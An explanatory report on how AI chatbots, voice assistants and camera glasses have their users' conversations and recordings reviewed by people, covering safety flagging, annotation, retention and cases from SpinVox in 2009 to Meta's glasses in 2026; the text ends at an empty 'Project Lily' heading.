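# Human review of AI users' conversations: what companies disclose and how it can be checked

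## What is human review of user conversations?

Human review means that a person reads, listens to or watches what someone said to an AI service or recorded with it. The service may be a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, a voice assistant in a smart speaker, or a pair of glasses with a camera. The reviewer may be an employee of the company or a contractor working for an outside firm that the company hires. When software alone handles the content, this is called automated processing. Every message to a chatbot goes through automated processing to produce the reply. People also review some messages, usually without any sign to the user.

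Human review of user conversations is older than chatbots. Documented cases run from a voicemail transcription service in 2009 to Meta's camera glasses and ChatGPT in 2026. Several of the companies had called the processing automatic or described it without mentioning the people who did it. Review can also happen on a large scale. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real prompts from a service with more than 900 million users.

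### The path of one message

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for help with a letter to her landlord. She types her name and address, says that the damp is making her asthma worse, and adds that she could kill him.

The company stores the message, though not necessarily on its own systems. OpenAI tells users on its help page about consumer data that it stores their content on its own systems and those of "trusted service providers" in the US and around the world. "Service provider" is the companies' usual term for an outside firm.

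Software then scans the message. The main tool is the classifier, a program that scores content for a property, such as the likelihood that a passage is a threat of violence. A score above a threshold set by the company flags the conversation for closer examination. A user's report can also flag a conversation. A low threshold catches more people who mean harm, but also many more who are merely angry. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company's classifiers work on text, images and audio in real time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists other detectors that run alongside them, including blocklists, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material.

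Her remark about killing him could well push the score over the threshold. At OpenAI, a trained reviewer would then read the flagged message, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in her behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses a person here because software can detect a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. After reading about the damp and the asthma, the reviewer would presumably dismiss the flag. If she then asked how to follow the landlord home, the reviewer could send the case for deeper investigation, and OpenAI could close her account. If the investigators found an imminent and credible risk to another person, OpenAI would notify the police. Such referrals are rare relative to the volume of chats. OpenAI made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no baseline to measure the figure by (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals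 in Q3 2026*).

People can also read messages that haven't been flagged. Companies sample ordinary conversations for annotation, in which people label, transcribe or grade real user content so that the company can test or train a system on it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) refers to "a subset of chats", and OpenAI refers to "select portions of content". Users can't work out from either phrase how likely their conversations are to be selected.

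Before annotators see a chat, the company usually tries to de-identify it by removing names, account numbers and other identifiers. De-identification covers two operations, which protect the woman to very different degrees. One cuts the link between the chat and her account. Google does this before it sends chats to outside firms, and Anthropic, in its help article *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, promises to do it before any review for model improvement. Cutting the link leaves the text as she typed it, with her name and address in the first line. The other operation scrubs the text itself. Anthropic writes that it uses tools to filter or obfuscate sensitive data, and OpenAI has a model for this called Privacy Filter. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes OpenAI's own warning that the filter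 can miss uncommon identifiers and can remove too little when it has little context. Constantin also writes that ChatGPT reviewers could see a summary of the user's "memories", the notes that the chatbot carries over from one chat to the next, and that these sometimes hinted at where the person lived. Even if every identifier were removed, the chat would still describe an asthmatic tenant, a damp flat and a quarrel, which might be enough for a neighbour to recognise her.

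The last step is keeping or deleting the conversation. If the woman deletes it, OpenAI and Anthropic both say they will erase it from their systems within 30 days. OpenAI makes exceptions for security and legal needs, and for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account. De-identification therefore protects her privacy during review but can also prevent her from deleting what she wrote. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if users let it train on them, according to *How long do you store my data?* If its systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the classifier's scores for seven.

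### Who reads, and for what purpose

Companies have people read conversations for safety monitoring, annotation and red-team review. The rules differ so much by purpose that a company's statement about human review can be true of its annotation but false of its safety monitoring.

Safety monitoring covers scanning conversations for dangerous or forbidden use and whatever the company does about what it finds. Trained staff and sometimes contractors read the conversations, and OpenAI also sends portions of content to outside firms for "safety purposes." There can be very few reviewers relative to the traffic. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group facing millions of messages, one of whom felt that she read people's diaries for a living. Flags determine what reviewers see, so they spend their day on the worst material on the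 service and on false alarms.

The system often has to let such a reviewer identify the user, at least in part. Judging a pattern of behaviour over time requires knowing that the messages came from one account, and banning that account or referring its owner to the police requires a way to trace the text back to the person. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and writes that it logs every access to user content. An access log of this kind records who opened what, when and why.

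An opt-out, a setting that is on until the user turns it off, does not usually stop human review for safety monitoring. OpenAI gives four reasons its staff and contractors may open a user's content: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support or fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving its models. Opting out removes only the last. Google's equivalent setting is "Keep activity". Switching it off stops human review of future chats for improvement, but Google still uses them for protection, "including with help from human reviewers". Anthropic also reserves the right to use flagged chats regardless of the user's choice. A good argument for this is that a person planning an attack would be among the first to opt out. But it also means that people like the woman with the damp flat cannot refuse a review triggered by a classifier's mistake.

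In annotation, by contrast, the reader is more often a contractor, the conversation more often comes from a sample, and the company tries to keep the reader from learning whose it is. Practice varies, though, and Anthropic limits access to a small number of its personnel who work on model training. Annotation normally depends on an opt-out or opt-in setting. OpenAI can use conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts for training unless the user opts out, whereas Anthropic, according to Constantin, told reporters that it reviews the chats of users who turn the setting on. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business and education customers.

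Users who have opted out can still share more of their chats than they intend when they give feedback. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply counts as feedback on the entire conversation. When a user with "Keep activity" off submits feedback to Google, the company also collects up to the last 24 hours of her chats as context, and its reviewers may read them.

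In speech recognition, annotation needs people because measuring the software's accuracy requires a reference transcript, made by someone who listened to the recording. The usual measure, the word error rate, is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. If the speaker said twenty words and the software got two wrong and left out one, the rate is 15%.

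A chatbot's answer is harder to assess, because there is no single correct wording. Google's reviewers assess whether a reply was low quality, inaccurate or harmful, then suggest a better one, which Google uses to train its models. The contractors in Cox's report rated and critiqued ChatGPT's replies, and internal documents he saw show them steering the model away from flattering users and from presenting itself as human. For training, someone has to judge whether a reply to a distraught tenant is kind or merely sycophantic. A company can have one model grade another, and OpenAI writes in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it increasingly uses synthetic data, which is generated by models. This reduces the amount of human reading, but people still need to check occasionally that the grading model's marks agree with theirs.

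Companies could also pay testers to invent conversations instead of reviewing users' conversations, but invented ones tend to be tidier than real ones. OpenAI gave a similar reason in an earlier version of its opt-out form, crediting its progress partly to "exposure to real world problems and data".

Contractor firms do much of this work. They recruit the reviewers, train them on the AI company's instructions and assign them conversations to read. The AI company can then enlarge or shrink the review workforce quickly, in many languages, without hiring anyone itself. Users have probably never heard of the firm whose staff read their conversations. OpenAI binds its service providers to confidentiality and security obligations, but its help page does not name the providers, and someone reading it might reasonably take "service providers" to mean data centres. Google refers more plainly to "trained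 reviewers from our service providers".

Red-team review is the least familiar of the three purposes. Staff examine real or staged misuse to find weaknesses in a model and build tests from them. In staged misuse, testers try to get forbidden help out of the model, and no user's privacy is at stake because the testers wrote the conversations. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a report to an international scheme under which AI developers describe their safety practices, places red-teaming after training towards human preferences and alongside product-level safeguards such as monitoring.

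Investigators of real misuse may follow a lead from account to account, instead of taking a random sample, to find out who is behind the accounts. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, describes an inquiry that started with some AI-generated social media posts and led OpenAI's investigators to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts of Russian origin. OpenAI banned the accounts, whose owners were promoting a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI's opt-out does not apply to this kind of review because it counts as investigating abuse.

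Companies then use what reviewers learn from misuse to improve their safeguards. Google lists updating its safety classifiers as one use of Gemini data, and Anthropic may use flagged chats to improve its internal safety models and for safety research. The tenant's letter could be used this way too, even though its author had refused to let the company train on her chats, because a sentence that sounds like a death threat but isn't one is a good test item for the next classifier.

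### The claims that companies make

Companies often tell users that the processing of their conversations is automatic, that the data is anonymous, that the company uses it only to improve the service, or that no one reads it. Each of these claims deserves separate examination.

When a company describes its review of conversations as automatic, at least one step usually is, but people may carry out others. In a statement about user privacy and its dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI promised "fully automated systems to detect safety issues" but added that serious cases might still go to a small, highly vetted team of people.

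Claims of anonymity depend on how well de-identification works. In its *User Content Opt Out Request* (2023), OpenAI wrote that "we remove any personally identifiable information" from data meant for improving its models. It now says it takes "steps to reduce" the processing of personal information in training. This is a weaker promise and much easier to keep, given what the company concedes about its filter.

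A statement that people access conversations "only to improve the service" may leave out other reasons for access, such as abuse investigations and legal matters. Even when accurate, it may tell users very little, because "improve" does not suggest that a stranger will read what they wrote. OpenAI's explanation of how it develops its models mentions users, "human trainers" and vendors as contributors, but a reader could finish it without learning that some of those people read users' chats.

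The claim that no one reads the conversations is the strongest and the easiest to disprove, since a single reviewer is enough. OpenAI has stated a similar goal. The same privacy statement describes plans for client-side encryption, which scrambles messages on the user's device, so that conversations would be "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". But the plan also includes the human team for serious cases. If its members can open a threatening conversation, the promise holds at most for chats that the detectors don't flag.

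## Which "automatic" voice services had people listening?

Voice companies made most of these claims years before chatbot makers did, and journalists disproved several of them by finding the people who listened. The best-documented cases come from seven companies. At SpinVox, a voicemail service, and Presto, a drive-through ordering company, people did part of the job while the customer waited. At Amazon, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook, software handled the user's request, and people later listened to some of the recordings to check its performance.

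### SpinVox

SpinVox was a British company that turned voicemails into text messages. *SpinVox: Why I Quit* quotes the company as advertising "a combination of artificial intelligence, voice recognition and natural linguistics". According to The Fonecast's *SpinVox hit by 'revelations' about voice-to-text conversion* (2009), SpinVox never explicitly said that computers converted the messages, but it worded its claims so carefully that many people believed they did. A journalist from the trade site mocoNews, who interviewed SpinVox's Christina Domecq, had assumed that the service "worked purely by algorithm". SpinVox told business customers slightly more. Mark Rock, whose firm used SpinVox for its audio service AudioBoo, complained in *Spinvox in a spin over privacy worries*: "The line we were spun is that humans were only used where necessary."

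In July 2009 the BBC's technology correspondent, Rory Cellan-Jones, reported that people converted the vast majority of SpinVox's messages to text, mostly in call centres in South Africa and the Philippines. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *SpinVox Under Fire* lists the BBC's evidence. A man who had worked on SpinVox messages at a call centre in Egypt said that he and his colleagues handled live messages, other staff had described the work on blogs, and a source at the company confirmed the overall picture. The Next Web (2009) quoted a former worker: "you have to start typing when you hear the message." The BBC also found that SpinVox had produced five very different transcripts of the same message. This is hard to explain if software did the work, since a program would normally produce the same text each time.

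SpinVox denied the central charge. The company said its system could "know what it doesn't know" and asked a person for help only when it needed to. According to Silicon UK's *Spinvox Denies Privacy And Faking Claims*, SpinVox also said that it anonymised and encrypted what its staff saw, and that the Egyptian call centre had failed a trial and had handled only training data. It told ITPro's *Spinvox fights back in voice message row* that it had only a few hundred call-centre workers for each market. But it refused to disclose the share of messages that software converted alone, which would have settled the argument, calling the figure "highly confidential and sensitive data".

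SpinVox probably relied on people for more than occasional help, but not for all of its transcription. Photographs leaked from one of its call centres in December 2008 showed software producing some of the text and staff apparently having to improve it. Orlowski's investigation for The Register, *SpinVox*, cited sources who put the number of transcribers far above what the company admitted. It also reported that unpaid staff in Pakistan took over their centre and sent "distress" text messages to subscribers in North America, who thought they were dealing with a machine. The staff may have typed these messages in place of transcripts, which wouldn't have required anyone's phone number.

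Orlowski suggests that a company might want to hide its typists because they raise security questions and because investors value a software company more highly than a transcription bureau, where every extra message takes up a typist's time. SpinVox lost £36 million on revenue of £2 million in 2007, so it needed its investors.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said that nothing prevented SpinVox from using people instead of machines, though it might help if the company were clearer about how likely this was. The ICO was more interested in where the data went. SpinVox had stated in the official register of organisations that handle personal data that it sent nothing outside the European Economic Area, yet it admitted having quality-control "partners" outside Europe. The ICO contacted the company to get the entry corrected if necessary, which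 ITPro described as merely a matter of updating the register.

### Amazon Alexa

Ten years later, between April and August 2019, reporters found that five of the largest technology companies had people listening to users' audio. Google, Apple and Facebook paused the work, while Amazon and Microsoft continued it.

Amazon told customers on its website that it used "your requests to Alexa to train our speech recognition and natural language understanding systems". As Digital Trends remarked, most people would imagine that only computers did this. Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?* quotes Amazon's marketing line that Alexa "lives in the cloud and is always getting smarter".

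On 10 April 2019 Bloomberg reported that thousands of people were working to improve Amazon's Alexa. Employees and contractors in Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania listened to recordings from customers' homes and offices, transcribed and annotated them, and fed the results back into the software. Two workers in Bucharest said that a reviewer could get through as many as 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift, most of them mundane. When reviewers couldn't make out a clip, they sometimes shared it with colleagues in an internal chatroom.

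Amazon replied that it used "an extremely small number of interactions from a random set of customers", and that the listeners could not identify those customers (Newcomb, 2019, *The ‘Less Sexy Side’ of A.I*). But a screenshot seen by Bloomberg showed that reviewers could see an account number, the user's first name and the device's serial number. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that team members with access to users' geographic coordinates could type them into mapping software and find a home address (Price, 2019, *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa*).

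The first part may well have been true as a percentage, but it gives a poor idea of how much listening took place. If 1,000 reviewers had worked at a tenth of the Bucharest pace, they would still have heard 100,000 clips a day. Many more people could have listened. Bloomberg Government's *Thirty Thousand Amazon Workers Could Access Alexa Data, FTC Says* (2023) reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had counted some 30,000 Amazon workers with access to Alexa recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, though most of them may never have opened a clip.

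Amazon did not pause human review. In April, customers who wanted to avoid it had to find two switches in the Alexa app, "Help Develop New Features" and "Use Messages to Improve Transcriptions", and neither label mentioned people. By August the company had added a way to opt out of human review, according to 9to5Mac.

### Google Assistant

Google had been more emphatic than Amazon. In a video for Dutch users, its employees responded to the question of whether Google eavesdrops with "No, you are not being eavesdropped". Google stated in its terms that it recorded and stored what users said to the Assistant, but did not mention that people could listen to excerpts.

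In July 2019, VRT NWS, the Belgian public broadcaster's news service, reported in *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room* that people were listening to Google users' recordings. A man who worked for a Google subcontractor showed the reporters the system he used, and they listened to more than a thousand recordings. They used addresses and other clues to trace some of the speakers, then played them their own voices. A couple from Waasmunster recognised their son and grandchild.

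Thousands of people around the world did this work, including about a dozen who worked in Dutch. Software produced a first transcript, and the worker corrected it, noted whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child, and wrote out every cough. One contractor said that he transcribed around 1,000 clips a week, according to Fox News' *Tech giant's smart speakers eavesdrop on private conversations, investigation finds* (2019). Google had replaced each user's name with a serial number, but workers often discovered who was speaking when they looked up names or addresses they didn't know how to spell on Google or Facebook.

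The workers also had little guidance on how to respond to what they heard. One had to describe a recording of a woman who was clearly in distress, and VRT's sources knew of no clear rules for such cases. The only specific instructions they had about sensitive material covered account numbers and passwords.

Google confirmed the practice the same month in a blog post, *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data*. It also accused one of its reviewers of leaking confidential data and promised to take action. Google wrote that its "language experts" reviewed around 0.2 percent of all audio snippets without seeing which accounts they came from, and that it told them not to transcribe background conversations.

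If Google drew the 0.2 percent of clips at random, someone who spoke to the Assistant once a day would have about a 52 percent chance of a reviewer hearing at least one of their recordings within a year (1 − 0.998^365). At ten requests a day, reviewers would hear about seven of that person's recordings a year. VRT reported that the system picked out commands that the software had trouble analysing, so the true odds for any one person could be higher or lower. If that report is right, reviewers would hear users with an unusual accent more often.

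German regulators then announced that Google would pause the review in Europe for at least three months, and Google told Fortune that the pause was global, as Harding (2019) reported in *Apple and Google Suspend Listening to Audio Recorded by Virtual Assistants*. In September, Google apologised and set out its changes in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant*. It would not save audio by default. Users could choose to have it saved through the Voice & Audio Activity setting, where Google would now explain that human reviewers might listen. People who already had the setting on would have to confirm it before reviewers could hear any more of their recordings. Otherwise, Google could have treated a choice people had made without knowing about the listeners as agreement to them. Google also promised additional privacy filters and said it would soon delete most stored audio after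 a few months.

### Apple Siri

Apple had promoted itself as the company that protects privacy, and it described its handling of Siri recordings in some detail. It filed them under a random identifier instead of the user's Apple ID. After six months it kept a copy without the identifier for up to two years, and a small number of recordings for longer, to improve Siri. MacRumors' *Contractors Working on Siri 'Regularly' Hear Recordings of Drug Deals* compared Apple's documents with a report in the Guardian and noted that Apple mentioned "anonymized rotating identifiers" but not that people listened to recordings.

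In late July 2019, a contractor who listened to Siri recordings, work Apple called grading, told the Guardian about hearing doctors talking with patients, business deals, apparent crimes and couples having sex. The contractor wanted Apple to tell users that people were listening. Apple confirmed the grading and, according to TechCentral, told reporters that less than 1% of daily Siri activations went to graders, that each clip lasted only a few seconds, and that reviewers worked in secure facilities under strict confidentiality rules.

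Accounts differed on how much graders could learn about users. The Guardian's contractor said the recordings came with data showing location, contact details and apps. Apple said they carried only a random identifier. A second worker, who worked for a firm called Globetech in Cork, also said Apple kept users anonymous and recalled hearing mostly ordinary commands, with only occasional personal details. The two contractors may have had different tasks. The Cork worker told the Irish Examiner that graders had to listen to more than 1,000 recordings per shift, as reported in MacRumors' *Apple Contractors Listened to 1,000+ Siri Recordings Per Shift*. That is about one every half-minute over eight hours. The worker understood why Apple had recordings graded but thought "the lack of consent was the issue".

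Apple suspended grading worldwide about a week after the Guardian's story and then ended its work with Globetech, and more than 300 contractors may have lost their jobs as a result. On 28 August it published *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), in which it admitted that "we haven't been fully living up to our high ideals" and apologised. It also put the share of requests sampled at less than 0.2 percent. This is consistent with the "less than 1%" figure from July, but readers in July could have assumed five times as much listening.

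Apple announced that it would resume grading in the autumn after making some changes. It would no longer keep audio recordings by default, but users could opt in to sharing their audio and opt out later. Only Apple employees, not contractors, would listen, and they would try to delete any recording that Siri had made by accident.

The opt-in was the biggest change, because users who did nothing would now stay out of the sample. Bringing the work in-house addressed the contractor's complaint that there was "not much vetting of who works there", though employees are also strangers to the user. The changes concerned audio more than text. Apple said it would keep using computer-generated transcripts to improve Siri, but did not say in its statement whether people would read them.

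Apple added the opt-in to iPhones in October 2019 with iOS 13.2. In January 2025, after agreeing to settle a lawsuit over Siri recordings, Apple said again that it kept no audio unless users had opted in.

### Microsoft and Facebook

Microsoft offered live translation of Skype calls and said in its terms that it might "analyze audio" of these calls to improve the service. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Contractors Hear Skype, Cortana Recordings* pointed out that a reader might think this meant one program was checking another.

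In August 2019 the technology site Motherboard obtained internal documents, screenshots and recordings showing that contractors analysed the calls. The clips usually lasted five to ten seconds, and in some of them people talked about their relationships or their struggles with weight, or had what sounded like phone sex, according to The Next Web (2019). Unlike most requests to a smart speaker, a call involves a second person, who may never have agreed to the analysis. Contractors also listened to commands for Cortana, Microsoft's assistant, and for the Xbox games console. Many of these were harmless, and one worker often heard children asking the Xbox to give them all the games for free, as The Next Web (2019) reported two weeks later.

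Microsoft continued the reviews without apologising. A spokesperson told Motherboard that the company "could do a better job specifying that humans sometimes review this content", and Microsoft rewrote its privacy policy and some web pages to disclose this. On 19 August, TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft’s privacy policy admits contractors listen to Cortana, Skype recordings* (2019) found that customers still had no way to opt out. They could avoid review only by giving up the service. Microsoft later moved the review of Skype audio to secure sites outside China, according to the security company Sophos.

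Facebook came closest to claiming outright that its processing was automated. It said in its data policy that its "systems automatically process content and communications you and others provide". It also listed "vendors and service providers" among the outsiders who received data, but described their work as analysing how people used its products. In April 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a US senator that the company did not listen through users' microphones to target advertising.

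On 13 August 2019 Bloomberg reported that Facebook had been paying hundreds of contractors to transcribe users' audio (Frier 2019, *Facebook Stops Recording Users’ Audio, as Contract Transcriptionists Express Ethical Concerns*). Some of the contractors worked for the outsourcing firm TaskUs, where staff had to call the client "Prism". Nobody told the contractors where the recordings came from or why Facebook wanted transcripts, and some felt the work was unethical because Facebook had not told users about it.

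Facebook replied that the audio came from people who had chosen to have their Messenger voice chats transcribed, and that the contractors were checking the software's transcripts of anonymised messages. This is different from recording people secretly, and Bloomberg's report did not contradict Zuckerberg's denial about advertising. But users who switched on transcription had no reason to think that a contractor might listen to their messages. Facebook said it had paused the work more than a week earlier, after other companies came under scrutiny. The Irish Data Protection Commission began examining whether the practice had broken European privacy law, according to IAPP's *Facebook halts transcription of audio chats*.

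### Accidental activation

Many of the most private recordings in these cases were made by mistake. A smart speaker's microphone is always on, but the device is only supposed to send audio to the company after it detects a wake phrase, such as "Okay Google" or "Hey Siri". A program on the device checks whether sounds in the room are similar enough to the phrase. If the program accepts looser matches, the device misses fewer real requests but records more people who weren't speaking to it. Google calls this kind of mistaken activation a "false accept".

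Devices could also activate by mistake without hearing anything like the phrase. An Apple Watch could activate Siri when it detected a raised arm and then heard speech. The Guardian's contractor called the number of accidental triggers on the watch "incredibly high" and said some of the recordings lasted 30 seconds. The Xbox also recorded people by accident.

The only count comes from VRT, whose reporters heard about a thousand Google recordings and found that 153 began without anyone giving the command. These included bedroom conversations, heated arguments, parents talking to their children and professional phone calls. Google wrote that such "false accepts" happened "rarely". Both can be true, because VRT counted mistakes among the clips that had reached reviewers, whereas Google was presumably referring to everything its devices heard. If the system favoured clips that the software found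 difficult, it would also have favoured scraps of conversation that weren't addressed to the software. VRT's count therefore can't show how often a speaker in a living room wakes by mistake, but it suggests that roughly one in seven of the clips reviewers heard came from people who had not meant to talk to Google.

A better-worded privacy policy would not have helped most of these people. The speaker's owner might have read it, but a visitor or a child would not have.

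Ending human review would not straightforwardly solve the problem of accidental recording either, because reviewers were one of the ways companies found out about it. Google said in September 2019 that the Assistant immediately deleted audio when it detected that it had woken by mistake. The 153 recordings were presumably cases it had failed to detect, though a person could recognise them within seconds. Apple's graders judged, among other things, whether the user had meant to wake Siri. Companies could instead measure the error by paying volunteers to keep a recorder running at home, but people who know about the recorder may talk differently. Google's other remedy was to let users adjust how readily their devices responded, so each household could choose whether to risk more accidental recordings or more missed commands.

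### Presto

Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold a system called Presto Voice that took orders at drive-through restaurants, including those of Carl's Jr. and Del Taco. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed that the system "eliminat[es] human order taking", according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Presto also reported that the system completed 95% to 99% of orders automatically at its largest customer's restaurants. In August 2023 it still said that the system took more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*

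The SEC found that in the first version of Presto's own technology, which restaurants began using in September 2022, people entered every order. Software turned the driver's speech into text for an agent abroad, usually in the Philippines or India, who typed the order into the restaurant's system. The software then read a confirmation to the driver. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing at a few restaurants in June 2023, could finish some orders by itself, but agents still had to enter about 70% of orders. Most restaurants kept the first version until at least December 2023.

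Presto's 95% figure counted an order as automated unless the restaurant's own staff had to step in, even if a worker in the Philippines typed the whole order. Presto later disclosed that the average by this measure was 85% across restaurants using its own technology. The higher rates at its largest customer came from software made by another company, Hi Auto. Presto had not checked those figures independently, and its executives knew that Hi Auto also used human agents to some extent.

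In October 2022 a senior Presto executive warned colleagues against quoting customers an "automation rate", because the term implied that nobody was supervising. Three months later another objected that Presto was boasting to investors about its accuracy without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work and all orders are processed by humans".

Presto itself disclosed its use of human agents after learning that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it told investors that agents abroad helped to enter and correct orders. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed them. In December it explained that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants testing the advanced version, and that the figure was 100% at all other restaurants using Presto's own technology.

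On 14 January 2025 the SEC ordered Presto not to violate the securities laws again. It imposed no fine and said it had considered the company's finances, cooperation and corrections. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to Mira (2025), in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*, Presto had already sold its assets in December to a group led by the investment firm Remus Capital, and the business continued as Presto Phoenix with the same team, customers and product. The SEC had acted on behalf of investors, and its order did not require anyone to tell drivers that a person in another country might be reading what they said.

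## What did the 2026 reports on Meta's glasses and ChatGPT show?

By 2026 the largest AI companies had mostly begun to mention human reviewers in their documents. Meta and OpenAI each had a sentence that allowed for human review, but a customer could read a good deal about either product without finding it. In both cases, most of the public learned about the reviewers from journalists.

### What annotators saw through Meta's glasses

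Meta sells camera glasses under the Ray-Ban brand with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica. Wearers can take photos and videos hands-free and ask Meta's AI assistant to translate something or describe what is in front of them. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*.

AI assistants learn to describe a room from pictures that people have already annotated. Meta hired Sama, an outsourcing company headquartered in Kenya, to do some of this annotation. On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, working with the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, published an investigation based on interviews with more than 30 Sama employees. Several had annotated video, images or speech for Meta, and some had worked on other projects. The reporters also spoke to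 former Meta employees in the US.

The annotators in Nairobi labelled, described and categorised the objects in images and videos. They also read transcripts of people's conversations with the assistant and checked whether it had responded correctly. According to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*, they told the reporters they had seen people coming out of the bathroom naked, people having sex, and bank cards filmed by accident. Some wearers had kept the glasses on while watching pornography. The transcripts included conversations about crimes and protests.

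Many of these people probably didn't know that the camera was on. One worker said of clips showing people undressing or on the toilet, "I don't think they know, because if they knew, they wouldn't be recording." Another, quoted in TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses say they see users’ most intimate*, described a clip in which the wearer left the glasses on a bedside table and the wearer's wife then came in and undressed. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy organisation NOYB, suggested that users may not realise the camera is recording when they talk to the assistant. If so, the problem differs from a smart speaker waking by mistake, because the wearer meant to ask a question but did not expect to send a video with it.

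The evidence for all this is testimony. The Swedish investigation doesn't count how often such clips appeared, whereas VRT's reporters listened to a thousand Google recordings themselves and could count the accidental ones. The workers said they saw such material regularly, which could mean several clips an hour or a few a week. Still, several people described similar footage, and former Meta employees confirmed how parts of the system worked.

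Meta used software to blur faces automatically before annotators received the material, and the former employees said that Meta was not supposed to use sensitive data for training. The annotators said that the blurring sometimes failed, and a former Meta employee agreed that the algorithms "sometimes miss", especially in difficult light. The Next Web wrote that nobody anonymised the footage before review. This is hard to reconcile with the former employees' account, and a filter that usually works but sometimes fails would explain why workers saw faces.

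Blurring a face in a video is harder than in a photograph because the software must find the face in every frame. A 20-second clip at 30 frames per second has 600 frames, so software that found the face in 99% of them would still leave it visible in six. One clear frame can be enough to recognise someone. The failures would probably come in consecutive frames, since a bedroom too dark for the software in one frame is usually too dark in the next. Even perfect face blurring would leave the body, the room and the bank card in view.

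### What Meta had told the wearers

Meta advertised the glasses on its website as built "with your privacy in mind". It also used the line "designed for privacy, controlled by you", which American consumers later quoted in a lawsuit accusing the company of false advertising.

Meta promised to store voice recordings for product improvement only with the user's active consent. But the assistant had to process speech, text, images and sometimes video to answer at all, and users could not turn this processing off. Meta also reserved the right to share the data with third parties. TechCabal notes that Meta's privacy policies mentioned human review of user content to improve products and ensure safety.

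It is less clear how much choice the wearers had over the footage reviewed in Nairobi. According to Fortune (2026), it came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. If so, Meta can fairly say that these users agreed to share their data and that its policies mentioned human review. But The Next Web describes users as agreeing to let Meta's AI systems process their footage, and someone who agrees to that would reasonably expect a computer to process it, not a person.

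Asking in a shop would not necessarily have helped either. The Swedish reporters found that European retailers gave inconsistent answers about whether the data stayed on the glasses or went to Meta. Tests cited in the investigation showed that many of the AI features needed a connection to Meta's servers.

The opt-in could not have covered the woman in the bedroom, because the account was not hers. A small light on the frame comes on when the camera is active, and Meta describes it as a privacy safeguard. People nearby who notice it can tell that they are being filmed, but it gives them no reason to think that a stranger may watch the footage. By September, the lawyers in the American lawsuit had added such bystanders to their complaint (Fortune, 2026).

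Meta responded to the investigation by saying that humans may review interactions with its AI. According to Kanchwala (2026), Meta did not directly address how footage of this kind had reached annotators. The response accurately described its policy, but few of the people upset by the story were asking whether Meta's terms permitted the practice. Citing the terms doesn't explain what they wanted to know, which was why a clip of someone on the toilet had passed through every check Meta had in place.

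### The end of the Sama contract

Less than two months after the investigation appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April 2026, Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy. That number comes from Sama, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026), which summarizes the BBC's reporting.

Meta said that Sama "don't meet our standards" but declined to say which standards it meant or when it had assessed the company. Sama said it was "surprised and disappointed" and had not heard of any shortfall before Meta ended the contract. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was retaliating against workers who had spoken out and that the standards in question were "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to that allegation.

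The timing supports Wambalo, but it would look much the same if Meta had a legitimate complaint. A company that learns its contractor's staff are watching people undress might reasonably decide that the contractor has handled the material badly. Meta would be more convincing if it had said what Sama did wrong. Sama could hardly have failed a standard by receiving the clips, since Meta supplied them and, according to a former Meta employee, was also responsible for the faulty blurring that the workers described.

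Whatever Meta's reason, the people who made the practice public, or their colleagues, lost their work. The same thing happened in Cork in 2019, when Apple dropped Globetech after the reports about Siri. This matters for disclosure because nearly everything the public knows about human review comes from reviewers who broke a confidentiality agreement, and future annotators will know that others lost their work. Sama's staff had signed extensive confidentiality agreements, worked under cameras and could not bring personal phones into the office. They told the reporters that anyone who asked questions risked dismissal.

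Until 2023, Sama's staff in Nairobi moderated Facebook posts for Meta, which meant looking at violence and sexual abuse for hours a day. After reports of trauma among moderators, Sama stopped that work and moved to labelling images, which people in the industry generally consider less harmful. Labelling footage from the glasses was closer to moderation than that suggests, because a camera that someone wears all day records whatever happens in front of it.

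Meta may have continued human review after ending the contract, since it still needed labelled footage and another firm could supply the labels. Data protection authorities in the UK and Kenya also began questioning Meta.

### Project Lily

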